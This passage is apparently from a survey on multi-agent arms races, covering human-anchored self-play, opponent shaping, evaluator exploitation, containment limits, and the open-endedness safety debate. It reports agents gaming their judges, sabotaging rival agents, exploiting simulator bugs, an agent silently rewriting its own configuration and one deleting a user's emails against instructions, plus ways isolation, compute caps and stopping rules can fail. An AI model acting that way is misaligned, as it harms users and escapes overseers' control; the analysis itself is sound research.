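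Suppose the anchor plays one action 90% of the time and another 10%, with rewards of 0 and 1 respectively. The agent plays the better action 23% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 94% of the time with $\lambda = 0.2$. If people had chosen that action only once in a thousand times, $\lambda = 0.2$ would give 13%. The agent therefore follows human habits when the rewards differ little and departs from them when another action earns enough extra reward. The Stratego programs used a similar penalty to make play converge, but here the anchor also influences which policy it converges to.

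*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reported that a Diplomacy program with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human moves as accurately as the anchor did and scored much higher. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then added the penalty to self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that players differ in how closely they follow human habits, so it plans against players with a range of $\lambda$ values. It chooses its own moves with a very small $\lambda$, which lets it respond to human-like play without copying human mistakes.

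Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agents against a mix of other programs, then in 200 games with 62 people. Each of these games had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | Training | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 29% | 26% |
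| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Self-play that starts from imitation, no anchor | 15% | not tested |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |

The two Diplodocus agents ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. Scores in games with people have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is fairly convincing, but its lead over BRBot could be chance. DNVI started from human play and drifted away from it, which suggests that the penalty has to stay in place throughout training.

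The same idea works in driving, where the payoff specifies even less of the desired behavior. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, rewarded cars only for reaching their destination and built the anchor from 30 minutes of recorded driving. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction, $D(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalizes a policy for neglecting anything a human driver might do. In the two-action example, this version gives the better action 32% and 82% instead of 23% and 94%.

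In 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky put one car among replayed human drivers. Anchored cars collided 14.7% of the time and unanchored ones 27.3%. When the same policy drove every car, the rates were much closer, at 6.4% and 8.9%, so the anchor mostly helped cars avoid collisions with drivers unlike themselves. The anchor also passed on some faults. Among replayed drivers, anchored cars left the road in 9.3% of trips, compared with 7.0% for unanchored ones, and this problem grew as Cornelisse and Vinitsky strengthened the anchoring penalty.

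More human data doesn't necessarily help. In the larger experiments of Cornelisse and colleagues, the rate of at-fault collisions was 1.4% with 10 minutes of human data, 0.7% with 30 minutes and 0.8% with 30 hours. The anchor also made the remaining collisions milder. The share that changed a car's speed by more than 15 mph was 23.3% for unanchored cars and 2.0% for anchored ones. On the 200 hardest scenes, however, anchored cars still caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of trips. All of these tests were in simulation, mostly with recorded drivers who can't react.

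An anchor requires a record of people doing the task reasonably well. It can also discourage good strategies that people have never found. AlphaGo Zero replaced some standard human corner sequences with its own, and a strong anchor would have made that harder.

### Taking the opponent's learning into account

If there is no human record to follow, an agent may still be able to influence what its opponent learns. An ordinary learner improves its policy as if the opponent were going to stay the same. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that looks one learning step ahead. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the numbers that define the two policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the players' expected returns, agent 1 tries to increase

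$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the step that agent 2 should take next if it is an ordinary learner, and $\eta$ is its size. That step depends on $\theta_1$, so agent 1 can change what agent 2 will find worth learning.

Foerster and colleagues tested this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Against an agent that always defects, defecting is the better reply, so both get −2 per round. Against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, steady cooperation earns −1 per round and steady defection averages almost −2. A learner facing tit-for-tat therefore has a reason to learn to cooperate, which also benefits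 the agent playing tit-for-tat.

Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 over 50 runs, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat. A further test mixed the two kinds and added a second-order version, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
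| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An ordinary learner gains by switching to LOLA, whether its opponent is another ordinary learner or a LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues wondered whether this would start an arms race in which agents try to anticipate their opponents, but a second-order version of LOLA did worse against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent did. They acknowledge that an adversary using a broader search might still find a way to exploit LOLA.

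LOLA also made play more stable in matching pennies, a zero-sum game with the same structure as the penalty kick. Ordinary learners kept changing strategy, while pairs of LOLA agents settled close to choosing each option half the time. An agent that exploits its opponent's bias becomes predictable, and LOLA accounts for the opponent's next learning step, which would exploit that predictability.

LOLA depends on a good model of the opponent. In one game, two agents collect coloured coins, and each is penalised when the other takes a coin of its colour. When LOLA agents could read each other's policy parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, while indiscriminate collecting would give 50%. The learning rate that agents assume for their opponent also matters. In *Learning in two-player games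 between transparent opponents* (2020), agents almost certainly cooperated when they assumed a rate about three times the true one, but defected when the assumed rate was far too low. *COLA* (2022) points out that two LOLA agents each wrongly treat the other as an ordinary learner, and calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant".

A newer method, Advantage Alignment, doesn't need to calculate the opponent's next step. An action's advantage $A$ is how much better it is than the agent's usual play. For two players, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces agent 1's advantage at time $t$ with

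$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term and $\gamma$ discounts older rounds. Suppose an action costs agent 1 one point and gives agent 2 two, and $\beta\gamma = 1$. If the sum over past rounds is +1, because things have gone well for agent 1, the total is +1 and training reinforces the generous action. If the sum is −1, the total is −3 and training discourages it. The result resembles tit-for-tat, and the method also works with more than two agents.

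Language models appear to need this kind of steering. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary multi-agent training consistently pushed them towards greedy play in social dilemmas, and proposed Advantage Alignment as a possible remedy.

The mix of agents in training can matter as much as the learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), learning-aware agents extorted ordinary learners, getting them to cooperate while keeping most of the benefit. Two extorters then pushed each other towards cooperation. A group with both kinds of agent learned to cooperate, but a group of only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection, because without ordinary learners nothing led its members to learn extortion.

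Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result from standard reinforcement learning. Their agents played half their games against another learner and half against fixed strategies chosen at random, without being told which. They had to work out during each 100-round game what they were facing, and this made them adaptable within a game. It also made them open to extortion. Weis and colleagues checked each step separately:

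1. An agent trained only on the fixed strategies learned to find the best reply during a game.
2. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the first one learned to extort it.
3. Two of these extorters, trained against each other, became cooperative.

The agents ended up defecting when they trained only with another learner or received information identifying their opponent. Language models also adapt within an episode and train on varied material, which is encouraging, but the experiments used small networks and only the prisoner's dilemma.

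Cooperation here develops from the agents' attempts to exploit each other, and it doesn't appear if only one side can make such attempts. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model on repeated games. One copy, the opponent, updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the "shaper", updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for how the opponent changed in between.

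| Game | Without a shaper, each player | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped. The opponent could have earned about 1 by defecting, so it had probably almost stopped trying that move. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting the same large animal but can settle for a safe hare, the shaper solved a coordination problem and both players gained equally.

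The method was the same in all three games, and whether the opponent benefited depended only on the payoffs. Learning awareness therefore lets an agent influence its opponent, and whoever sets the shaper's reward determines the purpose of that influence. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that models that keep learning from their interactions after release could be vulnerable to such influence. However, they tested only one small model, and its players chose from a fixed set of moves without talking.

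### Judging which challenges are worth setting

Agents that generate their own tasks need a different kind of steering, because a task can have the right difficulty and still be pointless. For example, an agent that has learned to collect three stones could go on to collect four, then five, and stay at the edge of its ability for a long time without learning much.

OMNI (open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness) uses a language model to judge which of the tasks an agent could learn next are interesting, given what the agent can already do. The idea is that language models have learned a good deal about what people find worthwhile. In OMNI-EPIC (2025), language models also write the environments as code, which provides far more tasks than the mazes and obstacle courses of earlier systems and so increases the need to filter them. Zong and colleagues describe OMNI-EPIC as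 filtering new environments by interestingness.

The theorem-proving experiment described earlier is modest evidence that such judges help. Removing the Guide led to worse theorems but lowered the solver's projected limit only slightly. It is also easier to judge whether a theorem is relevant to a known set of theorems than whether it is interesting in general.

Even if a judge makes few mistakes, many of the tasks it accepts can be bad. Suppose 95% of the tasks that a generator writes are dull, and the judge accepts 2% of the dull ones and 90% of the interesting ones. About 30% of the accepted tasks are then dull. If training also rewards the generator for acceptance, it will tend to learn to write the kinds of dull tasks that the judge accepts, and the dull share will rise. SCOPE's solver exploited its judge in this way when it learned to write longer and longer answers. Using the judge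 only to filter tasks, not to reward the generator, should weaken this pressure but wouldn't remove the judge's original mistakes.

Zong and colleagues list exploitation of the evaluator among the main ways such systems can fail, and recommend testing them with evaluators that played no part in training. Some systems let the evaluator change along with the agents. This might keep agents from adapting to one evaluator's quirks, but scores may then rise because the evaluator has become more lenient. Zong and colleagues consider exploitation a greater danger when a system can change which behaviour it rewards.

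### Changing the rules around the agents

A designer can also change the payoffs and leave the agents as they are. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting gives a payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A fine of more than 1 for each defection therefore makes cooperation the best response. If an enforcer catches only a quarter of defections, the fine has to exceed 4. An enforceable agreement can have the same effect if both players commit in advance to paying the fine.

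However, enforcement strengthens bad agreements as well as good ones. A binding contract would have held the vending-machine agents to their minimum price, at the customers' expense. Rules for agents have to cover which agreements are allowed as well as how they are enforced.

Anthropic argues that people rely on institutions that agents lack. Traders with bad reputations lose business, courts discount testimony from interested parties, and reviewers check one another's claims. Agents start with no reputation to lose and have no court to appeal to. Reputation may also be harder to establish among agents because anyone can copy or repurpose an agent, so one with a bad record could return under another name. Anthropic presents these as open design problems and does not claim to have tested remedies.

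Other researchers have tried some rule changes in simulation. Zong and colleagues mention a 2020 system that learns a tax policy to change economic agents' incentives, and a 2024 system in which social norms evolve over generations of agents. A rule-maker that learns can respond when agents find a loophole, but it also joins the arms race, and the agents may learn to influence it.

Anthropic's experiments with organising agents gave mixed results. In one, groups of agents built an online fantasy game. Assigning roles or making one agent the chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor. In another experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in open-source software, using a shared forum, peer review and a separate agent that made the final decision on each finding. They found 266 flaws, while agents working alone found 21. But the group used about four times as much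 text, and roughly half its findings came from code that the lone agents weren't told to search. In the code that both searched, they were about equally efficient. The agents in the group also shared a goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about rivals.

The clearest evidence about rivals comes from the three agents that fought over one codebase. Many of their truces included a request for a human to step in, although nobody had set up a procedure for this. Referring the dispute to a person avoids the bias in the agents' own tournaments, provided the person answers in time.

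Speed is the main difficulty. Agents can lock one another out within minutes, and Anthropic notes that present institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough. Simple technical limits might gain some time. In the codebase experiment, each agent had enough access to disable the others' accounts. Removing that access would have prevented the most forceful moves, though Anthropic didn't test this. Zong and colleagues propose points at which people can intervene, continuous monitoring, and the ability to restore a system to an earlier, checked state, but they describe these as aims and don't work out how to achieve them.

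## What bounds an arms race, and whether its course can be predicted

Anyone who wants to intervene in an arms race needs some idea of how far it would go if left alone. Some races end because the agents run out of things to learn, or because further gains take too many resources. Others continue until someone imposes a limit.

### How much there is to discover

A finite game has a best achievable level of play, though nobody knows how far the strongest Go programs are from it. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, argue that arms races alone produce limited innovation. In two-player zero-sum games, they say, improving agents end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in cycles, so they meet fewer new situations. This corresponds to the narrow upper end of the spinning top described earlier. However, self-play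 can run short of new situations before the game does. KataGo's self-play had stopped producing one kind of problem that the game still contained.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that lasting innovation also needs other kinds of interaction, such as learning from one another and forming groups that act as larger units. These have limits too. If inventing something takes much more effort than copying it, imitators may outcompete inventors until little is left to copy. The argument rests mostly on biology, and they acknowledge that multi-agent programs had not yet achieved this kind of innovation.

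Leibo and colleagues describe a similar process in human history. Growing populations compete harder for resources, which prompts innovations. People copy the useful ones, more people survive, and the population grows again. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill when one master dies. This can continue until the population reaches the number of people its environment can support, called its carrying capacity, and no further innovation can overcome that limit. Leibo and colleagues make this claim only about human culture, but a simulated world also contains a limited amount worth learning.

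AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained in a successor to XLand with 25 billion possible task variants, and the system prioritized tasks the agent could learn from. According to Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, the novelty of what AdA learned began to level off after about a month. A larger network or more tasks let the agent handle a wider range of environments, so the limit depended on both the agent and its world. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off in the same way once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow.

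### What each gain costs

Escalation can also stop while there is still plenty to discover, if each gain makes an agent worse at something else. The clearest evidence comes from the bacteria and viruses mentioned at the start, whose escalation gave way to fluctuation. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) combined tests of infectivity and resistance with data on a viral gene that affects infectivity. The paper attributes the slowdown to growing disadvantages for bacteria that resist many kinds of virus and for viruses that infect many kinds of bacteria. Because many other species face such disadvantages, it suggests that arms races may generally end this way.

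If the burden of resistance limits an arms race, escalation should go further when that burden is lighter. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, compared six populations of bacteria and viruses in a rich medium with six in a medium that had a tenth of the nutrients. They sampled each population at six points over 24 days and tested its viruses against its bacteria in 14,400 combinations. In an arms race, viruses should do better against bacteria sampled before them than against bacteria sampled after them.

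Five of the six well-fed populations showed this pattern, compared with two of the six poorly fed ones. This is weak evidence on its own, since chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in eight. However, a mathematical model supports the result. It suggests that extra food can reduce the disadvantage of being resistant, and that it also supports larger populations, in which bacteria meet viruses more often and gain more from resisting them. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, increased contact more directly by mixing populations in soil, which shifted them from fluctuation to an arms race.

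An arms race can also end when one side can no longer counter the other. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes early laboratory studies in which the race lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles, where a cycle is new resistance in the bacteria followed by new infectivity in the virus. The race ended when the bacteria evolved resistance that the virus couldn't overcome.

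Software agents also get worse at some things as they improve at others, but developers can often reduce the loss. A defender that learned to resist jailbreaks became worse at conversation until its developers added ordinary conversations to the training. Such trade-offs therefore probably limit programs less than they limit bacteria. Computation is still a limit, and one side may need more of it than the other. In the nine-round Go experiment, most of the computation went on finding attacks. Change can also slow for other reasons. In Core War, it slowed partly because the set of opponents kept growing.

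### When agents can write code

POET's walkers could face only terrains described by five numbers, a limit that doesn't apply to agents that write code. Momennejad and Raileanu argue in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) that most existing systems vary the tasks within a single family of worlds. They propose that a small set of basic operations, with rules for combining them, could produce an unlimited range of solutions. Ten operations in sequences of eleven steps give 100 billion possibilities, four times as many as AdA's 25 billion task variants. But most of those sequences would be useless, and AdA stalled despite having so many variants.

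Writing tasks as code therefore removes the limit set by a fixed list of tasks, but the race is still limited by the learner's capacity, the computing budget, and the difficulty of telling good problems from bad ones. Language models that wrote their own programs collapsed when those programs weren't filtered, even though they could have kept writing new ones forever. An agent that could get more computing time, or change how its work was scored, would weaken some of these limits too. Changing the scoring wouldn't make the agent better at the task, but it could keep the race going long after the results had stopped being useful.

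### Limits imposed from outside

A developer can keep the agents in an isolated simulator, cap their training, freeze one side, or stop the process when a warning sign appears. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) recommend isolated environments and restrictions on real-world actions while better oversight methods develop. They also suggest limiting how much each output may differ from the last. They offer these as directions for research and don't test them.

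Isolation holds only if the agents have no way out, including through mistakes in the simulator. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents found several errors in their simulated physics by trying to win. Isolation also ends when somebody puts the trained agent to use, so it can contain an agent only during training.

A cap on computation requires someone to count all of it, and the same amount achieves more as methods improve. For example, the Stratego program Ataraxos outdid DeepNash with far less training. A cap on training rounds does not limit adaptation within a single episode. The agents that fought over one codebase escalated to sabotage within hours, without any training.

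A budget for change between successive outputs has a different weakness, because small changes can compound. If each output may be 5% more complex than the last, the fiftieth can be more than eleven times as complex as the original without breaking the rule. Such a budget also needs a limit on the total distance from a fixed starting point.

Freezing one side works only if everything that affects its behaviour stays fixed, including its notes and settings. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that one copy of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's accounts, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Freezing also leaves the frozen side exposed, because the other side can keep searching for a weakness, as researchers did to beat KataGo.

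A stopping rule needs a measurement that changes when the danger does. The win rate between two rivals may not change, since it can stay at 50% while both become far more capable. The rule also has to work when the agent doesn't cooperate. In another OpenClaw case, a user had told the agent to ask before acting. The agent lost this instruction when it compressed its memory and started deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Because a rule that exists only in an agent's memory can disappear, it should be enforced by a separate program that can cut off the agent's access.

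### Learning that can carry out any computation

A developer who could forecast an arms race would know which limits it needed. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved that no general method of forecasting can exist, even with perfect knowledge of the game. They studied the continuous learning rule whose stepwise version is multiplicative weights. If $x_i$ is the probability of strategy $i$ and $A$ is the payoff table, the rule is

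$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\big((Ax)_i - x^{\mathsf T}Ax\big),$$

so a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the average. It is one of the "no-regret" rules, under which a player's regret per round shrinks to zero.

The proof constructs a game in which this rule behaves like a computer. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a universal Turing machine can run any program. The construction has three steps:

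1. It starts with equations from research on fluids that describe a point moving on a sphere. The point's path reproduces the steps of a universal Turing machine.
2. Andrade and colleagues extend the equations to the space around the sphere, so that nearby points move towards it, and shift everything so that all coordinates are positive.
3. An existing technique converts these equations, without approximation, into the learning rule on some payoff table.

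The players' starting probabilities then encode a program and its input, and learning brings the players' strategies into a certain region exactly when the program stops with a given output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, so no procedure can tell, for every starting point in this game, whether the players' strategies will ever enter a given region.

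Unlike the chaos found in small games, this obstacle to prediction remains even when the starting point is known exactly. An observer can watch the process run, but however long the strategies have stayed outside the region, they might still enter it.

The theorem leaves open whether many particular systems can be predicted. Andrade and colleagues note that it may not apply to specific games and learning rules. Their example may need a game with as many as $10^{17}$ strategies, although they think this bound is far too high. They treat convergence to equilibrium as a special case of entering a region, but a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, so the theorem alone does not show that convergence to equilibrium is undecidable.

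Real programs also learn in steps. For multiplicative weights, the paper proves only that small enough steps can imitate a computation of limited length, and leaves the unlimited case open. Developers usually need to predict only a fixed number of updates, such as whether an agent will develop a certain strategy within the next 10,000. The theorem doesn't rule out answering this by running a copy of the training for that many updates. Doing so may take a lot of compute, and it doesn't help if the copy is itself dangerous to run.

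### No rule that always settles

An unpredictable path would matter less if every path ended at an equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no learning rule in a very general class can guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game. The class consists of deterministic rules that depend only on the players' current strategies and leave those strategies unchanged at an equilibrium. They count a rule as convergent if some quantity falls whenever play is away from equilibrium and is constant across each connected group of equilibria.

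The counterexample is a two-player game in which each player has three moves and the equilibria form a closed loop. If a rule converged in this sense, it would gradually shrink the whole space of strategies into a thin band around the loop. This is impossible because the band has a hole that the full space lacks, and continuous movement can't create a hole, just as a rubber disc can't shrink onto its rim without tearing.

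This is a demanding definition of convergence. Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule under which play drifts upwards across a disc and every path ends on the rim, where the equilibria are. The rule still fails their definition, because small errors could carry play along the rim back to the bottom, where it would start drifting upwards again. This kind of failure matters in practice because real programs always have small errors.

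The exact counterexample depends on a coincidence in the payoffs, and changing them slightly usually breaks the loop. For games without such a coincidence, Milionis and colleagues show that a convergent rule always exists. The rule computes one equilibrium in advance and moves straight towards it. But every known method can take exponentially long to find an equilibrium, and a rule that needs one before it starts does little learning. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that this difficulty is unavoidable. If every game had a convergent rule that was easy to compute at each step, there would be a fast general method for finding equilibria, which most researchers think doesn't exist.

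Settling for approximate equilibria doesn't always help. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), a preprint of the theorem, describes a family of games in which no rule of this kind reliably gets close to equilibrium. "Close" means that no player could gain more than about 0.09 by changing strategy, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. The result still holds if the payoffs change slightly, but it assumes that the rule also stays put at approximate equilibria.

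The theorem doesn't cover rules that use randomness, as most training does. Even jumping to a random set of strategies each time would eventually land near an equilibrium, although it could take exponentially long. The theorem also doesn't conflict with the methods that settle in two-player zero-sum games, because it concerns rules that must work in every game. It is a reason not to assume that the strategies of a mixed group of agents with partly shared interests will eventually settle.

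### What can still be forecast

The experiments with bacteria suggest that we can predict which conditions favor an arms race. More food and more contact both made one more likely than fluctuation, although nobody could have predicted the next mutation. Similarly, Nolfi and Floreano got their robots to cycle through the same strategies less by giving the prey better eyesight, but they could not have predicted how the robots would use it.

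In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether there are such regularities in open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a fixed goal. They start from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's suggestion that human-level intelligence would probably not appear if evolution ran again from the beginning. The evidence from isolated continents and laboratory evolution is mixed. With programs, researchers can repeat the process from the start as often as their computing resources allow. The programs in the Core War runs drifted towards similar behaviour but had different code, which suggests that what agents can do may be easier to forecast than how they will do it.

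Repeated runs help predict the course of an arms race only if future runs resemble them. But developers keep introducing larger models, new tools and different sets of rivals, any of which can change the strategies available to the agents.

### The dispute over open-ended systems

Hughes and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, think AI systems need to be open-ended if they are to surpass people across a wide range of tasks. They define the term by an observer's ability to predict. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting output $T$ after seeing the first $t$ outputs. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable:

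- Novel: for every $t$ and every $T > t$, some later output $T'$ has $\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$.
- Learnable: seeing more outputs always helps, so $\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$ whenever $t < t' < T$.

A television showing random noise fails the test because the viewer soon learns that it is noise, and after that nothing about it is new. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays new, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

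The argument for open-endedness is that a model trained only on a fixed collection of data can't stay novel forever to an observer who has learned the same data. A system that goes beyond human knowledge must therefore produce ideas, test them and learn from the results. Hughes and colleagues think nobody is likely to be able to assemble a sufficient collection efficiently in advance, though they don't rule out that one could exist. Language models that write and solve their own problems are a step in the direction they proposed, although many of these systems soon ran out of useful problems.

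Ecoffet and colleagues are more worried about whether anyone can control such a process. In ordinary training, designers reward roughly what they want, but in open-ended search they reward something indirect and hope good results follow. The agents may then develop aims of their own. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, for example, but people want many other things and use birth control.

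Ecoffet and colleagues don't think it is entirely bad for agents to depart from their reward. Much of what people value, such as art and justice, came from departing from what evolution rewarded, so forcing agents to stick to a crude reward could be worse. They compare a society where scientists share everything with one where a central agency controls all research. The first will probably discover more, including new weapons. They leave open how to get the benefits without the harm.

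Sheth and colleagues argue that unpredictability is part of the definition of open-endedness. If some later output is always harder to predict, safety tests on current outputs can't show that later ones will be safe. This is true for an observer who stops learning. But the definition also includes a learnability condition, under which an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given output. Continuous testing would therefore help, but it wouldn't guarantee safety, because the definition doesn't limit how wrong even an up-to-date observer can be.

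They also claim that no system can maximise speed, novelty and safety at once. Their main example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. The product grew faster than its security, but that doesn't show the trade-off is unavoidable. Careless software had the same problem long before anyone built open-ended AI.

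Sheth and colleagues answer several objections. Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperation without outside control, but Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a less constrained one. Others value open-ended methods because they expose weaknesses, as automated attackers do. Sheth and colleagues agree, but say the same methods can produce new failures. Still others fear that caution will slow useful work. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want broad restrictions on development, but elsewhere in the paper they say the risks must be addressed before further development, which seems to amount to such a restriction.

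The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues also treat safety as essential, and say that people must be able to understand what a system produces. By their definition, a system that nobody can follow is no longer open-ended for human observers. The two groups differ mainly over timing. Hughes and colleagues want safety work to proceed alongside the development of the systems, because the solutions may depend on how the systems work, while Sheth and colleagues want the main risks dealt with before deployment.

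AdA and POET ran short of new things to learn in isolated simulators. One remedy Hughes and colleagues suggest is to use the internet as the training environment. That would supply far more to discover, but it would give up the isolation that Sheth and colleagues recommend.
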